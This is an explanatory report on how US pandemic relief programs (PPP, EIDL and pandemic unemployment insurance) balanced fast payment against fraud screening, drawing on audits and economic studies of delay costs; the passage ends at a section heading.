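# Speed and verification in emergency relief: automated screening in PPP, EIDL and pandemic unemployment insurance

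## What were the relief programs, and why did speed and checking conflict?

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan program (EIDL) and pandemic unemployment insurance were three of the largest pandemic relief efforts in the United States. PPP and EIDL sent money to small businesses, and unemployment insurance sent money to people who had lost work. Congress created or enlarged all three in 2020, mainly through the CARES Act, which became law on March 27. Together they paid out roughly $2.1 trillion. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, 48 federal agencies distributed a total of $4.5 trillion in pandemic relief.

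Between March 15 and April 4, 2020, one in ten American workers filed for unemployment. On April 10, the White House budget office told agencies to put rapid payment first. Checking every application before paying keeps honest people waiting, but an agency that pays on an applicant's word will pay some liars. The 2020 programs relied heavily on self-certification, in which an agency accepts an applicant's signed statement of eligibility without outside evidence.

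### Who paid whom

PPP was a new program that lent money to small businesses and nonprofits so that they could keep paying their staff. It forgave the loan if the borrower spent the money on payroll, rent, utilities and other costs the law allowed. According to USAFacts' *What do the CARES Act and the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) mean*, a business could borrow up to two and a half times its average monthly payroll, to a maximum of $10 million. A café with a monthly payroll of $30,000 could ask for $75,000, or $150,000 if the owner falsely claimed twice that payroll.

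The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that backs loans to small firms, ran PPP. Private lenders took the applications and made the loans, and SBA guaranteed each loan in full, so a default cost the lender nothing. Lenders also earned about $46 billion in fees. Congress gave SBA $1.5 billion to administer PPP and its other pandemic programs. By June 2023, SBA counted about 11.5 million PPP loans worth $792 billion, an average of about $69,000 each. Applications were open from April to August 2020 and again from January to May 2021.

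EIDL grew out of an older program of loans to businesses hurt by disasters. Businesses applied directly to SBA, which decided on the applications and made the loans itself. The loans, eventually as large as $2 million, carried low interest and did not qualify for forgiveness. SBA also paid small grants, called advances. From March 2020 to May 2022 the program paid out $378 billion in loans and $27.2 billion in advances, $405 billion in all. Although the advances were a small part of the money, they created much of the work, because small sums offered to a very broad public drew a huge number of applications. SBA received about three times as many applications for EIDL as for PPP. GAO gives slightly different totals for the two programs, $800 billion for PPP and $385 billion for EIDL.

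Unemployment insurance is much older than either and works differently. Each state runs its own program under federal guidelines, and in normal times state taxes on employers pay for the benefits. (The usual count of 53 states includes the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands.) The federal government pays for most of the extra help in a recession, including a great deal in 2020. Benefits totaled about $900 billion between April 2020 and May 2023.

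Among the three additions the CARES Act made to the existing system were extra weeks of benefits for people who had used up their ordinary entitlement and a flat federal supplement to every weekly payment (Isaacs and Whittaker, 2022, *Unemployment Insurance*, a report for Congress). The supplement was $600 from the end of March to late July 2020, and $300 from the end of December 2020 to early September 2021. Seventeen weeks at $600 come to $10,200 on top of the underlying benefit, and claimants could backdate some claims, so a single false claim could be worth a lot. Isaacs and Whittaker think the size of the supplement may have attracted criminals.

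The third addition, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), matters most for checking. Ordinary unemployment insurance excludes the self-employed. PUA covered them, along with independent contractors, gig workers and people with a short work history, if they had lost work because of COVID-19 and could neither telework nor take paid leave. According to GAO, PUA offered up to 79 weeks of benefits by the time it expired in September 2021.

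For an ordinary claimant, a state can look up the wages that employers report to it every quarter. It had no such records for freelance photographers or ride-hailing drivers, who had never been part of the system. The CARES Act also required states to let PUA applicants certify their own work history and eligibility, as GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024) explains. Applicants did not have to show any evidence of earnings for the first nine months, until Congress changed the rule in December 2020.

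### What a screen can get wrong

Pre-payment screening means checking an application before paying out any money. In PPP's 2021 round, for example, SBA's software compared each application with public records and with Do Not Pay, the Treasury's service for checking payees against lists of people who are dead, debarred or in debt to the government. The software also applied 19 rules, such as one that checked whether the business was still active. If something failed to match, the software flagged the application with what SBA called a "hold code", and the loan could not proceed until somebody resolved it.

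A screen of this kind can flag an honest, eligible applicant (a false positive) or let a fraudulent application through (missed fraud). A false positive leaves a real business or an unemployed worker without money, perhaps for weeks. Missed fraud costs taxpayers money, and it can also hurt people whose identities were stolen. SBA had to set up a process to stop billing them for loans that thieves had taken out in their names. Tightening a given screen usually reduces missed fraud but produces more false positives, though better data can reduce both.

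Screening is also meant to detect two separate kinds of lie. Identity verification checks that applicants are who they claim to be. Eligibility verification checks that a real applicant meets the program's rules, such as having had a business or a job to lose. In its guidance to states, the Labor Department calls a claim in someone else's name "identity fraud" and the use of false information to get benefits the claimant does not qualify for "eligibility fraud."

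An applicant who passes an identity check may still be ineligible for relief. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) describes an applicant who used invented documents to get $346,600 from EIDL for a nonprofit in December 2021. Even a perfect identity check would not have caught the invented profit and loss statement. SBA flagged the application, partly because it could not find the tax records it needed, but staff cleared the flags after talking to the applicant and receiving more paperwork. Conversely, a thief who applies in the name of a real shop owner may pass every eligibility test, because the shop exists and its tax returns are in order.

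The official statistics use both "improper payment" and "fraud", which have different meanings. An improper payment is a payment of the wrong amount or to the wrong person, whatever the reason, including underpayments. Fraud requires a willful lie. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OIG Oversight of the Unemployment Insurance Program* lists four main causes of improper payments in unemployment insurance, and fraud is only one of them. The others are claimants who do not meet the rules on looking for work, claimants who keep claiming after they return to a job or who misreport earnings, and employers who are slow to explain why someone left. Some claimants in the second group are lying and some have misunderstood a form. States differ on how much evidence of intent they require, so one state may record as fraud what another records as error.

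The Labor Department estimated that 35.9 percent of PUA payments were improper, and SBA estimated that 40.5 percent of PPP loan forgiveness was improper in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2024). These are not fraud rates, and Labor officials have said that nobody can derive one from their PUA review. GAO's estimate of fraud across all unemployment programs is much lower, at 11 to 15 percent of benefits.

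SBA also sorts fraud by how certain it is. It calls a loan potentially fraudulent if the loan shows warning signs, a stage it compares to an airport metal detector, which often goes off for something harmless. A loan becomes likely fraud after the agency has reviewed it, and confirmed fraud only after a criminal investigation or a court has settled the question. SBA's inspector general later put the losses above $200 billion, while SBA put them at $36 billion, largely because the two were counting loans at different stages.

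### Why the same screen can look good or bad

An agency can judge how much to trust a flag by its precision, the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent. Precision depends on both the screen and the share of all applications that are fraudulent. Suppose a program receives 1,000,000 applications, and its screen flags 80 percent of the fraudulent ones and 5 percent of the honest ones. The table shows the precision for two rates of fraud.

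| Of 1,000,000 applications | If 10% are fraudulent | If 3% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Honest applications | 900,000 | 970,000 |
| Frauds flagged (80%) | 80,000 | 24,000 |
| Frauds missed (20%) | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Honest applicants flagged (5%) | 45,000 | 48,500 |
| All flags | 125,000 | 72,500 |
| Precision | 64% | 33% |

The screen is identical in both columns. When fraud is rarer there is less of it to catch, so the correct flags fall from 80,000 to 24,000. The wrong flags barely move, because nearly everyone was honest to begin with and 5 percent of nearly everyone is still a large number. In general:

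precision = (fraud rate × catch rate) ÷ (fraud rate × catch rate + honest share × false-flag rate)

With these settings, the screen flags more honest applicants than fraudulent ones when the fraud rate is below about 5.9 percent. To get back to 64 percent precision at a 3 percent fraud rate, the agency would have to cut its false-flag rate from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent while still catching as much fraud, which would be hard.

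During an emergency, an agency does not know its fraud rate, and the rate is likely to change. GAO found more fraud in PUA than in the other unemployment programs, so a screen with fixed error rates would have had higher precision (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) on PUA claims than on ordinary ones, even though it was no better at telling fraudulent claims from legitimate ones. Precision also leaves out the fraudulent claims that the screen missed, which are harder to count.

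### Paying first and chasing later

The alternative to screening is to pay and chase, which means paying first and then trying to find and recover wrong payments. Some of this is unavoidable, since a state may learn only after paying that a claimant had gone back to work the week before. But it worked badly as the main defense in the pandemic. According to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), states had reported $55.8 billion in unemployment overpayments of all kinds from March 2020 through March 2023 and had recovered $6.8 billion, about 12 percent. They had identified only $5.3 billion of the overpayments as fraud, while GAO estimated fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, a figure the Labor Department considers too high. The first difficulty was therefore finding the fraud, before states could try to recover the money.

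The government has pursued PPP and EIDL fraud for longer than the programs lasted. In 2022 Congress doubled the time limit for prosecuting it to ten years, and SBA was still sending demand letters in September 2026. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eastern District of Texas joins DOJ Fraud Division, SBA, and SBA OIG* (2026), SBA's administrator, Kelly Loeffler, linked 870,000 suspended borrowers to $39 billion in suspected fraud.

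### How checking slows payment

Checking can delay money at three points, and they call for different remedies.

Building the checks was the slow part in 2020. SBA did not have its automated PPP screen running until January 2021, when it had already approved about 66 percent of the money. Its full checking process for EIDL was not in place until mid-2021, after it had paid out about 55 percent of the money and approved about 97 percent of the loans. States were also building checks, and many had to work with old computer systems. In April 2020, 35 percent of the states that GAO surveyed were verifying government-issued identification for PUA; the share later peaked at 85 percent. Some states applied new checks only to new claims and kept paying people they had approved earlier without those checks.

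Even setting up the payment systems took weeks. States took an average of 38 days after the CARES Act to make their first PUA payment and 50 days to make their first payment under the program of extra weeks, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021). States with modern computer systems were 8 days faster for PUA and 15 days faster for the extra weeks. States can do this kind of work before an emergency, when it doesn't delay payments.

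The agency then has to run the check on each application. A computer can do this almost instantly when the agency already has the records, as in a search for duplicate bank accounts. It takes longer when someone else has the information. A state deciding an ordinary unemployment claim may have to ask the former employer why the job ended and wait for a reply, but under the federal standard it should still pay 87 percent of claimants within 14 or 21 days. Some records may not be available at all, as when the law kept SBA from using EIDL applicants' tax records until 2021.

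The last step is manual review, in which a person examines each flagged application. The length of the queue depends on the number of flags and the number of reviewers. SBA began the pandemic with two full-time staff on its anti-fraud review teams and later had 280. If each reviewer cleared 20 files a day, 280 people would need about 22 working days to review the 125,000 flags in the first column of the table, and two people would need more than 12 years. At a 3 percent fraud rate, the 280 reviewers would finish in about 13 working days, but two out of every three people waiting would be honest.

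## What did waiting for money cost businesses and workers?

The case for paying before checking depends on how much a wait hurts honest applicants. Economists measured that harm in 2020 for small firms whose PPP loans came late and laid-off workers whose benefits did. The loss to workers is fairly clear, and large after a few weeks. Economists still disagree about whether a ten-day wait did lasting damage to employment at businesses.

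### The ten-day gap in PPP

Lenders approved the first PPP loans on April 3, 2020, and by midday on April 16 they had used up the $349 billion Congress had provided. Congress added $321 billion, and approvals resumed on April 27. A shop approved on April 15 got its loan, while a similar shop a few places further back in the queue had to wait until the end of the month, even though nobody had found anything wrong with its application. Economists call this a natural experiment because an accident of timing sorted similar firms into early and late groups, much as a researcher might do at random.

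Doniger and Kay (2021), in *Ten Days Late and Billions of Dollars Short*, used the gap to estimate the effect of delay on jobs. They could not see which workers' employers had borrowed, so they compared metropolitan areas. For each area, they calculated the share of loans approved between April 14 and April 28 that came after the gap, on April 27 or 28. The share was 48 percent in Miami and 35 percent in Philadelphia. They then used the government's monthly household survey to see whether employment through October fell behind in areas with a larger share of late loans.

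Each additional percentage point in a place's share of late loans was associated with a 0.14 percentage point increase in May nonemployment, the share of people recently in the labor force who had no job (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). The estimate adjusts for local industries, COVID-19 cases, lockdowns and changes in unemployment benefits. On these figures, Miami's nonemployment in May was about 1.8 points higher than it would have been with Philadelphia's share of late loans, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.9. The effect was still 0.10 in September, but by October it was small enough to be due to chance. Layoffs explain most of the effect in May. By late summer, the main cause was that employers were calling back fewer laid-off workers.

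Public employees, whose employers could not borrow from PPP, showed no effect, which is some evidence that the loans were responsible. Most of the harm was at very small firms. The May effect was 0.45 points (standard error 0.17) for workers at businesses with fewer than 10 employees and close to zero for those at firms with 10 to 499 employees, although the estimates for the larger firms are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

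Small firms were also more likely to wait. Doniger and Kay report that 55 percent of loans over $5 million were made in the first round of funding, compared with 17 percent of loans under $150,000, because banks tended to serve existing customers and larger firms first. Studies reviewed in Qu's *Structure, Risk, and Access to Credit* (2025) found that Black-owned and other minority-owned businesses were less likely to get loans in the early rounds and relied more on online lenders.

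Doniger and Kay first estimated that 10 percent more money at the start, about $35 billion, would have meant 2.8 million more jobs. In the published version, *Long-lived employment effects of delays in emergency financing for small businesses* (2023), they lowered the estimate to more than 2 million jobs through the summer and more than 1 million through the fall.

### Late loans or big cities?

The method works only if the share of late loans in each place was a matter of luck. Gorbachev, Luengo-Prado and Wang (2023) argue in *The Tail That Wagged the Dog* that it was not. They repeated the analysis with county payroll records, which cover more than 95 percent of American jobs, and found that the whole effect came from the most populous 1 percent of urban counties, a group of twelve that includes Los Angeles, Cook County (Chicago) and Miami-Dade. Late loans had no significant effect on employment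 in the other urban counties or in rural counties.

They argue that COVID-19 hit the largest cities early and hard, which increased demand for loans and slowed lenders, so more loans were late. The same cities then recovered slowly for other reasons. Office workers stayed at home, and the restaurants and dry cleaners that served them had fewer customers. The pandemic's effect on these cities would then explain both the late loans and the weak recovery, and the delay would not have caused the weak recovery. The results for hotels, restaurants and entertainment are consistent with this explanation. These businesses had little cash coming in, so a delay should have hurt them most, yet the share of late loans in those industries did not predict their employment.

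Gorbachev and colleagues also used phone-location data to compare customer visits at individual businesses, matching each PPP borrower to a non-borrower of the same type in the same few blocks. By the end of the period, borrowers were getting about 15 percent more visits than their neighbors. The difference between borrowers paid just before the gap and those paid just after it was small and statistically insignificant, so getting a loan mattered much more than getting it ten days sooner. They cite a 2022 study by Cole that reached the same conclusion from the payroll records of firms with a median of five employees.

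This is a serious but not conclusive challenge. The county payroll records leave out the self-employed, for whom Doniger and Kay found an especially large effect in May. Gorbachev and colleagues agree that delay did more harm to businesses without employees, at least in the household survey. Customer visits are also an imperfect guide to jobs, since a café can serve as many customers with fewer staff.

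*First Come, First Served* (Denes, Lagaras and Tsoutsoura, 2021) linked PPP loans to credit-agency files and compared firms paid in the last four days before the funding gap with firms paid in the first four days after it. The late firms were 0.9 percentage points more likely to be behind on a bill, from a base of about 20 percent. Their total credit was 12.7 percent lower, and their supplier credit was 23.8 percent lower. In April 2021 the researchers looked the firms up on Google Maps and found that late borrowers were 15 to 17 percent more likely to have closed for good.

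Only 2.2 percent of the borrowers had closed permanently, so that last figure amounts to between three and four extra closures per 1,000 late borrowers. Doniger and Kay count about 720,000 loans approved on April 27 and 28, which would imply roughly 2,500 extra closures.

Denes and colleagues also found that late borrowers had 4.5 percent fewer customer visits, which conflicts with the finding of Gorbachev and colleagues even though both used data from the same company, SafeGraph. The results likely differ because Denes and colleagues allowed for national trends in visits but not local ones. If late borrowers were more often in big cities, where people stayed at home for longer, then part of the 4.5 percent is due to location. The closure estimates are somewhat more reliable because they hold up after allowing for state and industry, but these controls don't account for differences between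 big cities and small towns in the same state.

Together, these studies make it doubtful that a ten-day delay had a large average effect on employment. The delay is more likely to have done some harm to the smallest and most indebted firms, and Denes and colleagues found that firms with weak credit before the pandemic suffered more.

### How many jobs did the money save?

The harm from a delay also depends on how much good the money does when it arrives. Autor, Cho and colleagues estimated in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022) that PPP preserved 2 million to 3 million job-years over 14 months. A job-year is one job preserved for one year, or two jobs preserved for six months each. Each job-year cost $170,000 to $257,000, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Where did the $800 billion Paycheck Protection Program money go?* (2022). Only 23 to 34 percent of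 the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and the rest went to owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers.

Granja, Makridis and colleagues (2022), in *Did the Paycheck Protection Program Hit the Target?*, also found small employment effects and gave reasons for them. Many firms used the loans for fixed costs such as rent or saved the money, and many would have kept their staff anyway. The hardest-hit regions did not get much more of the money.

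Doniger and Kay are far more optimistic, putting the total at about 13 million jobs, at $43,000 each. They assumed that without PPP each firm would have needed 15 extra days to find money elsewhere, and that a day's delay did the same damage throughout the program as it did in April. They call these assumptions "perhaps valiant". Part of the disagreement arises because they counted jobs, while Autor and colleagues counted job-years. If PPP made each of the 13 million jobs last three months longer, the total would be 3.25 million job-years, at about $171,000 per job-year.

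The rest of the disagreement comes largely from firm size. An early version of the study by Autor and colleagues compared firms on either side of the program's usual limit of 500 employees, so it measured the effect mainly on the largest borrowers. Doniger and Kay note that the effect could be much bigger at a firm with five employees, and their estimate for firms with 100 to 499 employees is close to that of Autor and colleagues. But The Hamilton Project's research review, *Lessons Learned from Support to Business during COVID 19* (2023), found mixed evidence for the smallest firms. Qu, who matched borrowers to similar non-borrowers, found that PPP raised employment by only about 0.07 percent on average between March and September 2020, with smaller gains for the smallest firms than for mid-sized ones.

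If only a quarter to a third of the money protected a job, most of it could have arrived a week or two later without anyone losing a job. All of it was exposed to fraud. The case for speed is weakest for large loans. The Hamilton Project found no credible evidence that the largest loans saved many jobs, although loans over $500,000 made up half the cost of the 2020 program. In Doniger and Kay's data, loans over $1 million were 1.7 percent of all loans and carried about 37 percent of the money. SBA later had 280 reviewers, who could have read all of these roughly 83,000 files in about 15 working days at 20 files a day each.

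Qu found that PPP improved borrowers' rankings by 1.2 percentile points for risk of failure and 3.2 for risk of late payment, and describes the program as more of a backstop for firms' finances than a jobs program. A delay could therefore harm firms in ways that employment figures don't capture.

Autor and colleagues write that aid was poorly targeted because the United States lacked the administrative systems to direct it to firms in distress, as other rich countries could, and so sent money to nearly every small business. A Cato Institute (2022) brief on their research likewise attributes the high cost per job to a design that put rapid payment ahead of precise targeting. Records showing which firms had lost revenue would also have helped to identify which firms were real.

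There is much less evidence on EIDL. Gusto's *Pandemic-era small business loans boosted payrolls by 5% a year later* compares 3,181 borrowers with similar customers of the payroll company. Payrolls rose in the first year, and the effect then faded. The comparison includes only firms that stayed customers for two years after the loan, so it leaves out those that closed. It also does not measure what a late loan cost.

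### Workers waiting for benefits

In July 2020 JPMorgan Chase's research institute used bank account data to study customers in ten states who had lost their jobs in the spring and received unemployment benefits by direct deposit. It grouped 19,708 of them by the week their first payment arrived (in late March, late April or late May) and compared their spending with that of customers who still had jobs.

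Households that got their benefits soon after losing work spent no less than employed households. For those who waited, spending fell about 2.25 percent for each additional week and was down 20 percent after two months. Their spending jumped when the benefits arrived. Among a larger group of recipients who started benefits in late March or April, spending rose from 8 percent below that of employed households before the first payment to 22 percent above it afterwards, probably because of the $600 supplement.

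These households spent about $1,500 a week before the pandemic, which allows a rough dollar estimate of what they lost by waiting. The table assumes that the loss grows evenly from week to week.

| Weeks waited | Fall in spending | Lost spending that week | Per day | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | $68 | $10 | $101 |
| 4 | 9% | $135 | $19 | $338 |
| 8 | 18% | $270 | $39 | $1,215 |

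Each day of delay harms a household more as its savings shrink. Verification that takes two days does very little harm, but a day at the end of an eight-week hold does about four times as much harm as a day at the end of the second week.

These figures are approximate and probably too low for the average claimant. "Spending" means all money leaving the account, including transfers to other banks, which makes the dollar amounts somewhat too high. But everyone in the sample had a bank account and had earned at least $12,000 in each of the previous two years. JPMorgan Chase expects unemployed people in general, many of whom have no bank account or an unsteady income, to cut back more.

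The bank-account estimates show a weakness in the federal deadline of 14 or 21 days for a first payment, which a claim paid on day 22 misses just as one paid on day 60 does. By those estimates, a household paid on day 22 would have cut its spending by about 7 percent, and one paid on day 60 by about 19 percent. The average delays in the new federal programs, 38 days for PUA and 50 days for the extra weeks of benefits, would mean cuts of about 12 and 16 percent if those claimants behaved like the bank's customers. Freelancers with irregular incomes may well have done worse.

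Paying benefits promptly seems to have done little harm to employment. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong, Greig and colleagues found that the larger pandemic benefits had a big effect on spending but only a small effect on how quickly people found work. Households that normally had little savings kept spending a large share of each payment even when they had more money than usual, so a late payment also reduces local businesses' sales.

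### What paying later can and cannot repair

Bank data show that spending recovers almost at once when a state pays an unemployed worker for the missed weeks in a lump sum. Back pay can clear an overdue bill, but it cannot undo an eviction or feed a family in a month that has already passed. It has the same limits when an agency stops payments that have already begun, as California did when it froze claims.

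A late loan can still cover a business's rent and supplier bills, but it cannot reopen a firm that has closed, and it may not bring back employees who have found other work. Lost credit is harder to recover from than unpaid bills but less permanent than closure. Among the borrowers Denes and colleagues studied, those whose loans came ten days late still had less credit eight months later, at the end of 2020.

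A day's delay is much harder to value for a business. The published estimate by Doniger and Kay implies that getting $35 billion out ten days sooner would have kept more than 2 million people in work through the summer. They put typical pay in a PPP-funded job at $43,000 a year, or about $11,000 for three months, so the lost wages come to about $22 billion, or roughly 6 cents per day for every dollar delayed. At that rate, a ten-day delay would cost a café with a monthly payroll of $30,000 and a loan of $75,000 about $47,000 in wages, more than half of three months' payroll. The typical borrower is unlikely to have lost that much, though a few firms with no cash left could have lost everything. If Gorbachev and colleagues are right, the typical loss was close to zero.

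## Which checks were removed in 2020, and who removed them?

In the spring of 2020, Congress, SBA and the Labor Department removed checks that would have delayed payment. Congress made the broadest change by writing self-certification into the CARES Act. SBA also dropped several checks that the law did not require it to drop, including a few that a computer could have run in seconds. Many states never had the checks they needed for the new unemployment program.

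### PPP: a signed form and a search for duplicates

Congress built PPP on SBA's main lending program, 7(a). A lender making an ordinary 7(a) loan checks whether the business can repay and whether it could borrow elsewhere, and often takes collateral and a personal guarantee from the owner. SBA guarantees only part of the loan, so the lender loses money if the borrower defaults. According to *Risk Awareness and Lessons Learned from Prior Audits of Economic Stimulus Loans* (2020), by SBA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the CARES Act waived the borrow-elsewhere test, the collateral and the personal guarantee. Those rules guard against default, so they made little sense for loans that Congress intended to forgive. But a lender with its own money at stake also looks closely at who is borrowing, and PPP's full guarantee removed much of the reason to do so.

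SBA wrote the detailed rules in six of the 15 days the law allowed and published them on April 2 so that lenders could start the next day. Borrowers certified that they had been in business on February 15 and that they needed the loan. Lenders had to collect payroll documents and follow the usual anti-money-laundering rules, but they could rely on borrowers' certifications, and SBA promised not to hold them responsible for false ones. Some lenders did more than the rules required.

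The lender then asked SBA for a loan number. GAO found that in 2020, SBA's only check before issuing one was a search for duplicate applications. A later audit by SBA OIG found that 4,260 borrowers had still received more than one loan between April and August, totaling about $692 million. That is less than 0.1 percent of the loans SBA had approved by the end of the year, so the search mostly worked against duplicates.

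By midday on April 16, lenders had approved 1,661,367 loans worth $342.3 billion, according to SBA OIG's *Inspection of SBA's Implementation of the Paycheck Protection Program* (2021). The 7(a) program normally lends $20 billion to $25 billion a year, so in 14 days lenders had approved the equivalent of at least 13 years of normal 7(a) lending.

SBA loosened the process further when the second batch of money arrived in late April. Lenders had a backlog, so SBA let them file applications in bulk and turned off some of the controls in its own system. One of those controls required lenders to enter the number of employees. In the first week, SBA issued loan numbers for 83,374 applications, worth about $4 billion, that left this field blank. Without that number, nobody could tell whether a firm was under the 500-employee limit or had asked for too much money per worker. SBA had also left the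 industry code off the application form to keep it short, although the size limit for some firms depends on their industry.

SBA OIG later ran simple tests on the loan records and found about 5,000 loans, worth $403 million, to businesses whose taxpayer numbers dated from after the February 15 cutoff. Nearly half of those businesses had registered after the CARES Act became law. Another 43,000 loans exceeded the legal limit for the borrower's number of employees, by $3.7 billion in total. Altogether the tests flagged nearly 55,000 loans worth about $7 billion, a little over 1 percent of the money approved by then. The tests would have taken little work to run before payment, but they would not have caught borrowers who invented a payroll and forged matching documents, a common method of PPP fraud.

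### EIDL: software first, then batches of 25 to 50

SBA made EIDL loans itself, so it had more control over the checks. Before the pandemic, a business applying for a disaster loan had to send its federal tax return, which SBA used to judge whether the business could repay. At least two SBA employees had to approve each loan, under the agency's "Rule of Two".

SBA began dropping these requirements before Congress told it to. In internal memos issued between March 18 and March 22, it stopped requiring tax returns and accepted a minimum credit score as proof that a business could repay, according to SBA OIG's *Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020). SBA lowered the minimum score on March 25 and raised it back up on April 11. An official explained both changes only as "policy decisions".

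The CARES Act followed on March 27. It removed the tax return requirement for nonprofits too, along with the test of whether an applicant could borrow elsewhere. Applicants could now certify their own start date, revenue and costs. Sources disagree on how far the law limited SBA's discretion. Staff of the House Small Business Committee write that it "forced" SBA to lend on credit scores alone. According to SBA OIG, SBA could either approve a loan on the credit score without a tax return or find another way to judge whether the applicant could repay. On that reading, SBA could have done more. But the Act made it hard to go back to using tax records, which SBA officials told GAO had been their main protection against fraud.

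Congress lifted the restriction in December 2020, and SBA started using tax records in April 2021. It could not use them to recheck the loans it had already made, because those borrowers had not given SBA permission to see their records.

SBA also handed EIDL processing to a contractor, which passed it to a subcontractor whose software began processing loans on April 6. SBA usually received about 65,000 disaster loan applications a year, but by April 10 it had received more than 4.5 million for EIDL. Its website had crashed for more than six hours on March 25, and an upgrade that day may have let applicants see other people's information.

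The software compared each application with public records and looked for signs of fraud. It recommended approving or declining the loan and flagged any concerns. Its bank account checks had two large gaps. The subcontractor estimated that 40 percent of banks did not collect enough information for the software to verify an account. The software also checked the account only once, so an applicant could pass with someone else's account number and then change it before SBA sent the money.

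By July 31, SBA had approved 281,414 loans, worth $14.3 billion, for which the final bank account number differed from the one on the application. Some of these applicants had mistyped a number, and SBA disputed that the pattern was evidence of fraud. Other cases are harder to explain as typing errors. For example, SBA received 22 applications from one internet address for 22 farms in six states, all with nearly identical finances. The account numbers then changed to accounts at three other banks, and SBA paid out $1.9 million.

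The software marked an application as clean when it found no major problem, even if there were several lesser warning signs, such as a phone number that did not belong to the business or a business registration that the software could not confirm. SBA team leaders approved clean applications in batches of 25 to 50, with little or no review. The Rule of Two remained in name only. SBA officials said they counted the software as the first reviewer and the team leader as the second.

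Loan officers handled the other applications under a target of at least four decisions an hour, and they did not always deal with the flags. The software flagged 38 applications from one applicant as possible fraud or duplicates. Different officers reviewed some of them, and SBA paid at least two, for a total of $384,600. The batches, the targets and the ignored flags were SBA's choices. The subcontractor was responsible for another fault. Its software did not consistently link applications that shared the same details until the subcontractor fixed it in mid-August.

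Even with so few checks, EIDL was slow. The CARES Act let applicants request an advance to be paid within three days, but SBA took an average of 22 days and paid fewer than a quarter of the advances on time. The average loan took 49 days from application to payment. SBA ran out of money in April, and it asked more than 90,000 people to apply again after it closed the original website. More checks might have made the wait longer, but much of the delay had other causes.

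### Pandemic unemployment: no proof of work

The Labor Department already had a program that paid quickly and checked afterwards. Disaster Unemployment Assistance helps people who lose work in events such as hurricanes and do not qualify for ordinary benefits. States pay claimants based on their own statements, and claimants lose their eligibility if they do not send proof of their work, such as pay stubs, a business license or a tax return, within 21 days.

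The CARES Act applied the disaster program's rules to PUA except where the two conflicted. In April 2020, the Labor Department told states that the proof-of-work rule did conflict, so it did not apply to PUA claimants. Elliot Lewis, the department's assistant inspector general for audit, objected on May 26 in *The Pandemic Unemployment Assistance Program Needs Proactive Measures* (Lewis, 2020), arguing that asking for documents after the first payment did not conflict with paying people at once. Under the department's guidance, a claimant who never sent any evidence could keep collecting an average of $775 a week, which combined the $175 average minimum benefit with the $600 federal supplement.

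The department's top lawyer and the head of its employment office replied on June 5 in *Response to the Office of Inspector General's (OIG) Alert Memorandum* (O'Scannlain and Pallasch, 2020). They pointed out that under the Act, the government "shall" pay anyone who did not qualify for other unemployment benefits and who certified a COVID-19 reason for being out of work. They argued that requiring proof of employment would add a condition that Congress had left out, which neither the department nor the states had the power to do. The law behind the older disaster program, by contrast, left the conditions almost entirely to the department.

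The department probably had the better reading of the law, but it left very little checking in place. O'Scannlain and Pallasch noted that states still had to see wage documents before paying anyone more than the minimum benefit. But $600 of the $775 did not depend on past wages, so a fraudster had little need to claim more than the minimum. The department agreed to raise the issue with Congress, which changed the rule more than six months later.

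States also lost the employer check on freelancers' claims, though nobody had set out to remove it. In an ordinary claim, the employer may tell the state that the supposed claimant is still at work. Freelancers have no employer to ask, so states needed other ways to catch people using stolen names. The department told states to use the same data matches for PUA as for ordinary claims. In spring 2023, GAO asked states which controls they had used, and 47 states and the District of Columbia replied.

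| Control in PUA | April 2020 | June 2020 | Peak month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration status database | 73% | 94% | 98% |
| Match with Social Security records | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Internet address check | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Data hub shared by the states | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| Data analytics | 44% | 58% | 92% |
| Government-issued ID | 35% | 58% | 85% |
| Outside identity verification service | 19% | 29% | 79% |

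The April figures make the states look somewhat worse than they were, because the average state did not make its first PUA payment until early May and some had no claims to check in April. The June figures are a better guide, and they show that about four in ten states were still not verifying government-issued ID and seven in ten had no outside service to confirm identities. The most common check was the immigration database, which states already used for ordinary claims.

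The survey may also overstate the states' controls, because GAO did not verify the answers and a state could report a control that it used on only some claims.

### The warnings

SBA's inspector general sent the agency two warnings on April 3, the day lenders approved the first PPP loans. In the one on PPP, the inspector general said that a larger guarantee might make lenders less careful and that faster processing would make warning signs harder to spot. The office's auditors had found similar problems in earlier loan programs. In a program set up after the September 11 attacks, SBA had told its loan officers not to question lenders' reasons for approving a loan, and auditors later could not determine whether borrowers had been eligible in 50 of the 59 cases they reviewed. After the 2008 financial crisis, auditors found missing or inadequate documents in 24 of 60 stimulus loans.

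The other warning, in SBA OIG's *Risk Awareness and Lessons Learned from Audits and Inspections* (2020), was that rushed disaster loans were more vulnerable to fraud. It gave the example of Hurricane Sandy, when loan officers misapplied a faster procedure in 15 of the 40 applications that auditors reviewed.

These warnings were right, but they came too late to change the PPP rules, which SBA had published the day before. They were also broad. The inspector general told SBA to set up "proper controls" without naming a specific check. The EIDL paper projected that the program would hand out $10 billion, about a fortieth of what it eventually paid.

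Labor's inspector general objected specifically to self-certification but could not get it changed quickly. Department of Labor OIG (2020) testified on June 1 that investigators were already seeing fraud by people who had certified their own eligibility. It expected at least $26 billion in unemployment money to be wasted. GAO's later low estimate, for fraud alone, was about four times as large. A later OIG audit found that the department's guidance to states had not sufficiently addressed the risk of fraud.

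The warning that got the quickest response was based on evidence from the program's own records. On August 10, SBA's inspector general briefed the agency's administrator on the changed bank accounts and the duplicate EIDL loans. That same day, SBA restricted batch approvals and told staff to resolve every flag before deciding on a loan.

### When the checks came back

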